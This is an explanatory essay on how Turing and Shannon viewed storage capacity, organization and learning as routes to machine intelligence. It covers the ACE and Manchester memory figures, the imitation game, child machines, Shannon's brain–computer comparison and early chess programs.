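# Is more memory and computing power enough for machine intelligence? Turing, Shannon and the scaling hypothesis

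## What the first computers could hold, and what they seemed to lack

According to the storage-capacity view, early computers fell short of human-like intelligence mainly because they had too little memory and computing power. Its best-known early advocate, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), predicted in 1950 that a computer with about 10^9 binary digits of storage would often pass for a person in conversation. Claude Shannon (1916–2001), the American mathematician and engineer who founded information theory, also expected machines to think, but he held that a brain differs from a computer in organization as well as size. AI systems have since improved as their builders made them larger, and adherents of the scaling hypothesis today expect general learning methods to produce increasingly general intelligence as size, data and computation grow.

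### Storage, speed and program

A bit, or binary digit, records one choice between two possibilities, written as 0 and 1. Ten bits allow 1,024 different arrangements, and every further bit doubles the number. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. A hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty decimal digits, can carry 10^150,000 different messages, which comes to about 500,000 bits. When two stores are joined, their capacities add. Turing wrote "binary digit". The statistician John Tukey had shortened it to "bit" in a Bell Labs memo of January 1947, and Shannon brought the word into print the next year, according to the entry *Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"* at History of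 Information.

The first large electronic computers, the British Colossus of 1944 and the American ENIAC of 1945, kept no program in memory. Operators had to re-route cables and reset switches by hand to give them a new task, as Copeland and Proudfoot recount in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can be given a new task by changing only what is in memory. The idea goes back to *On Computable Numbers*, a 1936 paper in which Turing imagined a universal machine. Its structure never changes. It reads a coded description of another machine from an endless tape and then does what that machine would do.

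Turing explained the electronic version by comparing it to a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper from a book of rules. The machine's store corresponds to both the paper and the rule book. An executive unit carries out the individual operations, such as multiplying two numbers, and a control ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. Each instruction is a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217 might mean "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in position 4302", with the last two digits standing for the operation. Other instructions send the control to a different place in the store if a given position contains a zero, which lets a short list of instructions do a long job by running repeatedly.

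A computer can be limited by its speed, its storage or its program. Speed determines how long a job takes, storage whether the job fits in the machine, and the program what the machine does with both. Turing listed all three in the final form of his main question, which asked whether one particular digital computer could play his conversation game, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program. Storage looked like the place to start because one fixed machine, the universal machine, can copy any other, so whatever makes one machine behave differently from another must be in the store. But a larger store only provides room for a program, and the program still has to come from somewhere.

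### A minnow's memory

In 1945 Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory, near London, where he designed a stored-program computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). He described it to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, which Copeland and Proudfoot call the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The main memory was to consist of 200 tubes of mercury, each five feet long. A crystal at one end of a tube turns electrical pulses into sound waves, which take about a millisecond to travel through the mercury. A second crystal picks them up at the far end, and a circuit cleans up the signal and feeds it in again. The information lasts as long as the signal keeps circulating. Each tube holds 1,024 bits, represented by the presence or absence of a pulse every millionth of a second, and the whole memory holds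 about 200,000. Turing thought this "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow".

In modern terms, the planned machine's 200,000 bits of memory would hold 25,000 characters of plain text, or one longish magazine article. Both the instructions and the numbers they worked on had to fit in it. Turing calculated that if instructions filled the entire memory and the machine obeyed each of them once at its slowest pace, it would finish in sixteen seconds. He expected it to do a human clerk's calculations in one ten-thousandth of the time.

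Engineers could already store a bit in a pair of electronic valves, which gave almost instant access, but storing an ordinary novel this way would have cost many millions of pounds. Tape was cheap but far too slow. Turing estimated that with three million entries on a tape, the machine would have to wind past a million of them on average to reach the next one it needed. The mercury tubes were a compromise, with an average wait of about half a millisecond. He concluded in the lecture that a large memory available at short notice mattered much more than fast multiplication, because without it a machine could do only rather trivial things. Even so, Copeland and Proudfoot report that Jim Wilkinson, his assistant at the laboratory, remembered him as "obsessed" with speed. Memory and speed were connected in practice, since a computer of this kind spent much of its time getting numbers in and out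 of the store.

The laboratory missed Turing's original timetable for the machine. A reduced version, the Pilot ACE, ran its first program in May 1950 with a few per cent of the memory he had specified. By then, a group at the University of Manchester had already built the first working electronic stored-program computer, a small experimental machine called the "Baby", which first ran on 21 June 1948. Turing moved to Manchester that year. In his 1950 paper, he put the capacity of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 bits, and in an itemised example at 174,380, almost all of it on 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each. He noted that a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently.

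People who doubted that such machines could think listed many things the machines would always lack. Turing collected some of them, including kindness, initiative, a sense of humour, the ability to learn from experience, and as much variety of behaviour as a man. He suspected that the doubters were generalising from the machines they had seen, each useful for only one narrow purpose, and he traced many of the limitations to very small storage. Small storage almost directly explains the lack of variety, because a machine with few possible states can do only a few different things. The argument is much less complete for humour or initiative, which would require a bigger store, but someone would still have to explain how the machine acquires them.

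Turing proposed the imitation game to judge whether a machine still fell short. It starts as a party game in which an interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and, in his final version, the woman with a man, so that the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides appearance and voice. Any subject is allowed, from sonnets to chess problems, and the machine may cheat, for instance by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine with the storage he named would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

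### Two versions of the view, and a way to fill the store

The storage-capacity view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, enough memory and computation alone will make a machine intelligent. In the weak version, capacity is the main shortage, and once engineers have supplied it, general methods such as learning will produce intelligence. Most people who have held the view, including Turing, held the weak version. In a 1947 lecture, he said that genuine intelligence would need much larger memories than anyone yet had, but he also asked for "a machine that can learn from experience". He said that letting a machine alter its own instructions would make such learning possible, though he admitted that this did not get anyone very far.

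The strong version is easy to refute because an enormous empty store does nothing, but that objection alone does not refute Turing's position. The weak version is harder to test. Much depends on how general the "general methods" are and how much new invention it takes to find them.

Turing himself sketched one candidate in 1948: networks of simple components, which he called "unorganised machines" and proposed to train to perform a desired function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alan Turing*, his biographer Andrew Hodges treats them as forerunners of neural networks, though they lacked the layers that later designers introduced.

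A modern neural network is a very large calculation that repeats one small step. In that step, a unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Many units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Text or pictures enter the first layer as numbers, and the last layer produces an answer. In a language model, the answer is a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A single layer of a thousand units, each with a thousand inputs, has a million weights.

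Training sets a network's parameters. They begin at random values, so the first answers are worthless. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its answer is from the right one, and works out for every parameter whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error. It then moves them all a little in the better direction and goes on to the next example. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the word that actually came next. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about geography. What the network has learned is stored in the final values of its parameters, which is why people now argue about the number of parameters much as Turing argued about storage capacity. But a parameter is a different unit from a bit. Engineers often use sixteen bits to store one parameter, and a network may not make good use of all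 sixteen.

### Tea in New York, a visit to Manchester

Shannon came to the subject from engineering. His master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that telephone switching circuits could express the algebra of logic, an insight that helped lay the groundwork for computer design (Liversidge, 1987, *Profile of Claude Shannon*). In 1941 he joined Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, where he worked on secret communications. He later built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze, and in 1950 he published a pioneering paper on programming a computer to play chess. He had no doubt that machines could think in principle. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in the biography *A Mind at Play*, opens with his remark, "I'm a machine and you're a machine, and we both think, don't we?"

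Turing arrived in New York in November 1942 to tour American encryption projects, including a speech-scrambling system at Bell Labs that Shannon was also analysing. In early 1943 the two met daily at teatime in the laboratory's cafeteria, where they could not discuss their secret work. In the *Information Theory* chapter of *The Information*, James Gleick writes that Turing showed Shannon his 1936 paper and that Shannon proposed feeding music and other "cultural things" to an electronic brain. Turing said he was not interested in a powerful brain, only a mundane one, something like the president of the American Telephone & Telegraph Company.

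Neither man left a contemporary record of these conversations. The fullest account is Shannon's, from 1977, quoted in the biography's chapter *Turing*. He remembered that they talked about simulating the human brain entirely and that both thought it should be possible "in ten or 15 years", but he added that it had not happened in thirty. He was recalling a wartime friendship decades later, and he made at least one mistake, placing the ENIAC in 1942, before its construction had begun. As he told it, the obstacles they saw were practical: the machines were slow, huge and expensive, and seldom ran for more than ten minutes without a fault. He did not mention a shortage of memory or any difference in organization between computers and brains.

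A few records from the period connect Turing and Shannon. In his 1947 lecture Turing reported that Shannon "tells me" he had won chess games playing by rule of thumb, so they had some contact after the war. In September 1950 Shannon came to London for a conference on information theory, where Turing spoke twice from the floor. In the surviving extracts, which Hodges reproduces in *Turing Sources*, Turing pointed out that Shannon's theory of information leaves out the work that computation takes. This is the nearest thing to a criticism of Shannon on paper. Turing also named "Dr. Shannon" among the people who, like himself, had tried playing chess by strictly following a written set of rules.

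On the same trip Shannon visited Turing in Manchester, where the computer stood downstairs from Turing's office. Turing was trying to program it for chess and wanted a better idea of what was happening inside it. He used an instruction that sent a pulse to a loudspeaker, or "hooter". A repeating stretch of program produced a note, so a practised listener could hear when the machine was stuck. Shannon still enjoyed the story in a 1982 interview, excerpted in Language Log's *Great but not good?*, and thought the hooter a great idea, though not really a very good one. The two never met again. No known document shows them arguing about storage, and their difference on that point is a reconstruction from what each wrote and said separately.

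## Turing: supply the storage, then find a way to fill it

Turing set out his views on storage across a 1947 lecture, a 1948 report, a 1950 paper and a 1951 radio talk, all reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004). Throughout, he expected engineers to provide enough storage, but he was much less sure where its contents would come from.

### Storage before speed

In the 1947 lecture Turing called storage capacity "the more fundamental requirement", but he was comparing it with speed, not programming. Copeland, who interviewed Turing's colleague Mike Woodger, says that Turing specified such a large memory for the ACE because he wanted to use it for experiments in machine intelligence.

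Those experiments needed enough storage for a program to change. Turing asked the mathematicians to imagine a machine whose initial instructions could sometimes modify themselves. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition and still produce useful results, perhaps more efficiently than before. Nobody would have foreseen that improvement when the machine was set up. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learned much from his master but had added much more by his own work, and he thought people would then have to call it intelligent. In his view, people used "acting like a machine" to mean a lack of adaptability only because earlier machines had too little storage to be given any discretion.

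Turing thought the human brain probably held about 10^10 bits, but that most of them were probably used for visual impressions and other comparatively wasteful purposes. He thought a few million bits might be enough for real progress, especially in a limited field such as chess. That was ten or twenty times the planned memory of the ACE, and a few thousand times less than his figure for the brain.

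### One design for every machine

Turing could treat storage as something engineers would increase without changing the rest of the machine, because digital computers are universal. In 1950 he explained universality using a wheel with three positions. The wheel moves to the next position every second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp lights in one of the three. A table with six entries describes the wheel's movement completely, giving the next position for each combination of position and lever setting. A digital computer can imitate the wheel by storing the table and the current position. Each second it looks up the next position, stores that in place of the old one, and reports whether the lamp would be on. Turing called anything that moves in definite steps like this a discrete-state machine. Given the machine's table and enough storage and speed, a computer can imitate any discrete-state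 machine, and an interrogator who sees only typed answers cannot tell the imitation from the original.

Storage limits which machines a computer can imitate, because the computer has to keep track of the other machine's current state. In general, this takes as many bits as the other machine's storage capacity, and the rules for moving from one state to the next need additional space. Adding storage therefore lets the computer imitate bigger machines without any change to its circuits.

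Turing gave a practical example in his 1947 lecture. The ACE worked in binary, but its users wanted decimal numbers, and engineers would normally have built a special circuit to convert between the two. Turing proposed storing instructions for the conversion in memory instead, which would take two extra mercury tubes. He applied the same reasoning to the brain in a letter that Copeland dates to about 1946, advising the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE instead of building a special machine. Even if a brain works by growing new connections between its nerve cells, Turing wrote, the ACE could model this growth by changing the data in its memory, without any change to its construction.

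In his radio talk, Turing said that imitating more complicated brains would require larger computers, but not more complicated ones. He admitted that this might seem paradoxical, but explained that all the extra complexity would go into the program.

That program cannot be a table like the wheel's. The Manchester computer had about 10^50,000 possible states, so nobody could write out its table, let alone a brain's. An imitator needs a compact set of rules for working out each entry as needed. A large enough universal computer can follow such rules, but its universality doesn't provide a way to find them.

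The argument also depends on a brain being a machine that a digital computer can imitate. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small error in the size given for one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the size of the next. He replied that an imitator only has to give the right sort of answer. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and would give a slightly inexact value for π. A digital computer could not predict that exact value, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 a little more than half the time, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two apart. In a radio talk, he named a further assumption, that someone could in principle calculate what a brain will do. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum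 mechanics rules this out, and Turing did not try to settle the point.

Turing did not always think of a computer's store as its memory. Dresner points out in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* that the machine in the 1936 paper was a model of a human clerk, and its tape stood for the clerk's paper. The machine remembered things through its limited number of internal conditions, a design Turing justified by saying that human memory is limited too. In this description, a longer tape would only have given the clerk more paper. By 1948 Turing was describing the same endless tape as an infinite memory. The mathematics had not changed, but the new description made it natural to compare a computer with a brain by counting bits.

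### A thousand million bits in fifty years

By 1950 Turing had a figure for the imitation game. Turing cited estimates of the brain's capacity that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and inclined to the lower ones. He believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total. He would be surprised, he wrote, if satisfactory play took more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a blind competitor would not draw on visual memories either. These are the main quantities he mentioned:

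| Bits | What Turing attached the figure to |
|---|---|
| 165,000 | The Manchester computer (1950) |
| 200,000 | The main memory planned for the ACE (1947) |
| A few million | Some real progress, especially in a field like chess (1947) |
| 10^7 | A store that was practicable with existing techniques (1950) |
| 10^9 | Satisfactory play in the imitation game (1950) |
| 2 × 10^9 | The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, eleventh edition (1950) |
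| 10^10 | The human brain (1947), and the lowest estimate he cited in 1950 |
| 10^15 | The highest estimate he cited in 1950 |

The figure of 10^9 looks more like a generous upper limit than the result of a calculation. It is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the whole brain, which is not a very small fraction, but only a millionth of the highest. Turing gave no reason for preferring the low estimates, and nobody could check how much storage the game takes until decades later. He thought computers were probably fast enough already, since some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

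Turing predicted that in fifty years an average interrogator would correctly identify a machine with that much storage no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet this standard and still be distinguishable from a person to some degree.

Turing made this forecast without betting on it. He called it a conjecture, and defended conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda, meant to make philosophers and scientists take the idea of intelligent computers seriously. On the radio a year later, Turing made the forecast stronger but less precise, giving no percentage this time. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering.

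The forecast assumed a great deal of engineering, because the Manchester computer had only about one six-thousandth of the storage it called for. Freddie Williams, who had developed the computer's electronic memory with Tom Kilburn, said in the same radio series that storing 500,000 digits would take at least 500 cathode-ray tubes or mercury delay lines, according to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. At that rate, 10^9 bits would have taken a million of them. Turing still thought engineering was unlikely to fall short. Within a year or two, as Jones recounts, researchers had developed magnetic-core memory, which used thousands of small magnetic rings and quickly turned memory from the least reliable part of a computer into the most reliable.

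On the radio, Turing said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. If he meant storage, and his 1950 figure for that computer still applied, the minimum would be only about 17 million bits, far below 10^9. But he may have meant physical size, because he added that a machine no larger than the existing one would do if people found sufficiently better ways of storing information.

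### A thousand digits a day

A store of 10^9 bits raised a problem that small stores did not. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, or roughly thirty instructions of the length planned for the ACE. At that pace he could have filled the whole Manchester store by himself in about six months, but 10^9 bits would have taken him a million days, which is more than 2,700 years. He calculated that about sixty people might do it in fifty years:

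1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

That estimate leaves almost no days off, and Turing also assumed that none of the work would be thrown away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

By Turing's figure, half of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fill the store, and copying it in would be faster than writing new material, but the machine would still need a program for holding a conversation. His calculation is best read as a rough estimate of the work involved in specifying, item by item, everything an adult knows and does.

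Turing's solution was to program a "child machine" and then teach it. He reasoned that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers would only have to write the first of these. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. If it really had so little mechanism, something like it would be easy to program. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The whole project would then take far less work than having sixty people spend fifty years programming an adult mind, which adds up to 3,000 years of work.

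Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will improve it instead of waiting for a random mutation.

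### How to teach a machine

Turing had already designed machines that start with little organisation. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, describe the unorganised machines of his 1948 report. The simplest kind consists of many identical units, each of which takes its two inputs from units chosen at random. Every unit is in state 0 or 1. At each tick of a central clock, a unit goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1, and otherwise to 1. Groups of these units can carry out any operation of two-valued logic, but a random network has no particular function. Turing therefore put a switch on every connection and called the result a B-type machine. Each switch either inverts the signal or blocks it, so a trainer can organise the network by choosing which connections work. Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an unorganised machine that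 training organises.

Turing claimed that a B-type network could do any required job, given suitable settings, enough units and enough time. As Copeland and Proudfoot point out, this is false for the network as he defined it. It cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, because no switch setting lets a signal through unchanged. Putting two switches in a row fixes this, since two inversions cancel out. The more serious problem is that Turing had no algorithm for training the network, so however many units it had, it was useless until someone found the right settings.

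Turing planned to simulate such networks and the teaching method on a computer, let the system run, and then drop in like an "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made. But by the time he had a suitable computer, his interest had moved to biological growth. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first computer simulations of neural networks in 1954, the year Turing died. Copeland notes that they did not know of Turing's work, and that their networks had at most 128 neurons.

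Turing got further with another design, the P-type, which learns from reward and punishment. It uses a table of what to do next in each state, rather than a network, and many of the table's entries are missing. When the machine reaches a missing entry, it chooses one at random and marks it as tentative. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Working on paper, Turing gave one of these machines an external memory and trained it until it was a universal machine. Copeland and Proudfoot identify it as the child machine that, according to the 1950 paper, he had taught "a few things". Turing thought the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success, and he had admitted in 1948 that the method was not enough like the way a child learns.

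Reward and punishment are also a slow way to fill a machine's storage. Turing pointed out that each one conveys at most one bit. A teacher who gave one every second for sixteen hours a day would need about 48 years to convey 10^9 bits. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed", he wrote. So he wanted other, "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, and could then do most of the teaching in that language. For example, if the machine had stored the statement that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher told it to do its homework, it would work out that it should start.

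In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture that Copeland dates to about 1951, Turing described what such a machine might keep in its memory. It would store, in order, every statement made to it or by it, and every move and card it had played. It would also keep indexes to this list, such as an alphabetical index of words with the times they had come up, or an index of patterns on a Go board. To make a choice, the machine would look up similar situations, see which earlier choices had turned out well, and at first go with the majority. Later it might also record its own thoughts and use new kinds of index.

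With this design, a machine could fill a large store from experience, without anyone writing the contents by hand. Its programmers would still have to decide which features of a situation to index and what to do when past cases disagreed. Turing proposed to start with crude rules and hoped that the machine would eventually improve them. He also worried that a teacher who knew how the machine worked could cheat by arranging the lessons to build up a structure someone had planned in advance, so he wanted a schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings.

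### Would storage have been enough?

One passage in the 1950 paper suggests that size alone might change what a machine can do. Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, he thought, are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. This is the closest he came to the strong version of the storage-capacity view, but he did not say that adding storage would be enough, and he admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

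Soon afterwards Turing wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming", which is incompatible with the strong version. The weak version is also an imperfect fit, because by then he thought engineers would probably supply the storage in time and the program would be harder. He still belongs with it because he hoped that most of the programming could be done by a general method, teaching.

In his radio talk, Turing treated knowing what to program as a harder problem than getting enough storage. He said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer cannot get enough paper, and would not know what to write on it anyway. He described the shortage of paper as a technical or financial problem, and not knowing what to write as "more fundamental". In 1947 he had called storage "more fundamental"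 than speed.

The mathematician Douglas Hartree had opened the radio series by insisting that even when a program modifies itself, someone has to think out the modifications in detail. Jones contrasts this with Turing's view that people who give a machine its orders need not know what the consequences will be. Turing compared giving these orders to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. But he conceded that researchers knew very little about how to program a machine to think, and said only that he believed the process would be closely related to teaching.

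That belief depended on his guess that a newborn brain, like a new notebook, contains little mechanism. Turing had no evidence for this and called it a hope. If the brain contains a great deal of mechanism, a child machine might be nearly as hard to program as an adult one. He was also undecided about how much to build into the child machine. He wrote that it might be as simple as possible, or it might start with a complete system of logical inference.

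## Shannon: the brain differs in organization as well as size

In 1953 the editors of the *Proceedings of the I.R.E.*, an American journal for radio and electronics engineers, asked Shannon for an article on current experiments with computers and where they might lead. His article, *Computers and Automata*, compared the brain with the computers of the day. He found the differences more useful than the similarities because they might show what the best models of the brain still lacked. He listed five differences: size, structural organization, reliability organization, logical organization, and the equipment for sensing and acting.

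### A million times more parts

Shannon put the number of neurons in the brain at about 10^10. A neuron either fires or does not, so he thought it somewhat resembled a relay, valve or transistor, which is either on or off. By that count, the brain had a million times as many parts as the largest computers. He repeated an illustration from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in which a computer with one valve for every human neuron would fill the Empire State Building and need all the power and water of Niagara to run and cool it. With transistors, the same machine might fit in an ordinary house and run on some hundreds of kilowatts, compared with about 25 watts for the brain. Shannon added that electronic parts are much faster than neurons, so a machine might need fewer parts than the brain.

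Shannon warned that a gap of six orders of magnitude made "extrapolation of function next to meaningless". People who had worked only with machines of about ten thousand parts therefore had no good grounds for saying that a machine with ten billion would think, or that it would not. Turing's forecast required a smaller jump in storage, about 6,000-fold, but that was also far outside anyone's experience.

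Turing and Shannon both used the figure 10^10 for the brain, but Turing was counting bits and Shannon was counting working parts. A bit on the Manchester computer's magnetic tracks did nothing until the machine fetched it, and the machine carried out one instruction at a time, whereas neurons can all be active at once. Adding storage to a 1953 computer would therefore have brought it closer to the brain by Turing's measure but hardly any closer by Shannon's.

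Shannon wanted his readers to take the comparison "well salted". He was not sure the neuron was the right unit to count. Neurons vary seemingly at random in number, placement and connections, which suggested to him that only their statistics might matter. A model could then average over the fine detail and might need far fewer parts than the brain.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The general and logical theory of automata*, had divided the study of complicated organisms into two problems: how the elementary units work, and how they are organized into a whole. The differences in structure and reliability that Shannon described both belong to the second problem. A single wrong connection could make a computer malfunction, while the brain as a whole does not seem to depend on exactly how each small piece is wired. Turing had started from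 a similar idea in 1948, suggesting that an infant's cortex is a random network that training organizes.

The brain also runs for decades without serious breakdown, although its components are probably no more reliable than a computer's. A malfunctioning computer, Shannon noted, produces meaningless gibberish. With Edward Moore, a colleague at Bell Labs, he studied how to build reliable circuits from unreliable relays.

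Four contacts are enough to show the principle. Suppose each contact does the wrong thing one time in ten, staying open when it should close or closing when it should stay open. Connect two in series, so that current flows only if both are closed. Then connect a second pair alongside the first, so that current flows if either pair lets it through. If each contact is closed with probability *p*, the whole group conducts with probability

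1 − (1 − *p*²)²

When the contacts should be closed, *p* is 0.9 and the group conducts 96.4 per cent of the time. When they should be open, *p* is 0.1 and the group conducts only 2 per cent of the time. In both cases the group is more reliable than a single contact. Replacing each contact with a copy of the group, which takes sixteen contacts in all, cuts the error rate to about 0.5 per cent when the contacts should be closed and 0.08 per cent when they should be open.

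In this example, extra parts increase reliability, so size and organization are not independent. Liversidge asked Shannon in 1987 whether the brain might use such a design. Shannon was sure it had some kind of redundancy, because it keeps working after neurons fail. But he guessed that making more neurons is probably easier for biology than working out sophisticated circuits. If he was right, some of the brain's size makes up for unreliable components, and a computer with more reliable ones would not need to be as large.

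### Logical organization

Shannon said the differences in logical organization seemed so great "as to defy enumeration", but he named a few. The brain largely organizes itself and adapts tolerably well to an enormous variety of situations. It can quickly set up stable control loops between the senses and the muscles, such as those needed to catch a ball. Computers, by contrast, looked to him like "idiot savants", far better than any human at long chains of arithmetic but clumsy at almost everything else.

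Shannon wrote that the brain can rapidly find what it has stored by means of many different "coordinate systems". A person can recall a friend from a face, a voice or the name of a street, for example. A computer of the time found a number by its position in the store, and a program that did not have the position had to search for it. Adding to the store gave such a program more to search. Turing had noticed the same difficulty, and in his lecture of about 1951 he proposed that a learning machine should keep several indexes to its memories. He treated the arrangement of memory as something a programmer could supply, while Shannon listed it among the differences between brains and computers.

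Shannon did not think this difference limited what a computer could do in principle. In the same article he explained Turing's universal machine and accepted that most digital computers, given unlimited memory, could imitate any other computing machine, though normally much more slowly. So if the brain is a computing machine, a computer with enough storage and the right program can do what the brain does, however differently the two are organized. Logical organization still matters in practice, because someone has to find the program and it has to finish in a reasonable time.

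The last of the five differences concerned contact with the world. Shannon thought the best artificial senses were "pathetic" beside the eye and the ear. His examples were Shepard's Analyzing Reader, which recognized printed type, and "Audrey", which could recognize the ten spoken digits. Human arms and hands can move in some sixty independent ways, while a computer-controlled milling machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could move its work in three. Most computers dealt only with numbers. Shannon returned to this point in a profile for *Vogue*, quoted in *The Man-Machines*, where he gave three aims for his work on robots: to give computers better sensory knowledge, better ways to convey their information to people, and ways to act on the real world. Turing's imitation game avoids most of the problem by using typed messages. But a machine that is to learn from experience,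 as Turing wanted, needs a source of that experience as well as storage.

### Why chess needs more than a large memory

Shannon had already worked through the case of chess in detail in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, and because people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. He argued that a successful program would force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

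In principle a computer could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves a side:

(10^3)^40 = 10^120 lines of play

A machine that examined one possible chess game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A machine with a "dictionary" of the right move for every position would not need to search, but chess has about 10^43 positions. Even at one bit per position, the dictionary would need 10^34 times the storage Turing forecast. In 1953 Shannon called a machine that relies on such a dictionary the least sophisticated kind of game-playing machine, practical only for games as simple as noughts and crosses.

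A machine therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon proposed a formula that adds up each side's pieces, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. A position's score is White's total minus Black's, so White wants it high and Black wants it low.

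The program then assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. For longer sequences, the program works backward from the last move, taking the lowest and highest scores in turn.

Shannon called a chess program that follows every line to a fixed depth "type A". To look three moves ahead for each side, it has to score about 10^9 positions. At one position per microsecond, which he thought very optimistic, that takes more than 16 minutes a move. It would also play weakly, since it might score a position halfway through an exchange of queens.

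A type A program needs very little memory. Shannon estimated that 3,000 bits would hold all the positions, lists of moves and scores the program was working on. The program itself would take more space, but he did not expect it to be long. The 200,000 bits planned for the ACE could have held more than sixty times that much working data. In 1947 Turing had suggested that a few million bits might allow real progress in a field like chess, but by Shannon's figures a type A program would run out of time long before it filled its memory.

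A "type B" program is selective. It stops only at quiet positions, where no valuable piece is under attack, and it follows promising lines further, up to about ten moves. It also rates each possible move before exploring it. Checks and captures get high ratings because they leave the opponent few replies, and the program becomes stricter about which moves it explores as it looks further ahead. Shannon took the idea from human players. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one experiment, a master chose a move after considering only 44 positions, while a type A program would have scored more than twenty million times as many.

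Shannon thought a type B program could play fairly strongly at human speed, but even that relied too much on "brute force" for him. A master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations and recognizes when a new position resembles one of them. People can grasp such a situation from one or two examples, but a computer needed someone to write an exact description, including every exception. In this example, "logical organization" means that the master's knowledge is in a form that brings up the right memory at the right time. Shannon said that a program should suit the computer's strengths and use more "brutal calculation" than people do, and he did not insist that it copy the master's organization.

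For a time, programmers followed Shannon's preference for selection. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when type A programs became stronger. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, a course page with a history of computer chess, dates the change to 1973, when David Slate and Larry Atkin gave up their overly complicated selective program, went back to type A and won the computer championship. Other programmers then began to follow them.

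The outcome partly supports the storage-capacity view. Faster computers made wide searches practical, and selective programs could discard a strong move that looked bad. But according to the wiki, better search algorithms also helped, and most programs today still search somewhat selectively, though they are closer to type A. Shannon was right that the choice of what to examine matters, but he expected too much from hand-written selection rules.

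### Small machines with the right design

Shannon's own machines show that a suitable design can do a lot with very little equipment. He and Moore built one to play Hex, a board game in which one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board with a chain of pieces and the other tries to connect the two sides. They used a network of resistors to represent one side's pieces as positive electric charges and the other's as negative, and a particular point in the resulting electric field determined the next move. The machine won about 70 per cent of its games against people when it moved first, which is an advantage in Hex. It often surprised its designers with odd-looking moves that turned out to be sound. It judged positions well but was weak at the detailed calculation that the end of a game requires, the reverse of what people expected from a computer.

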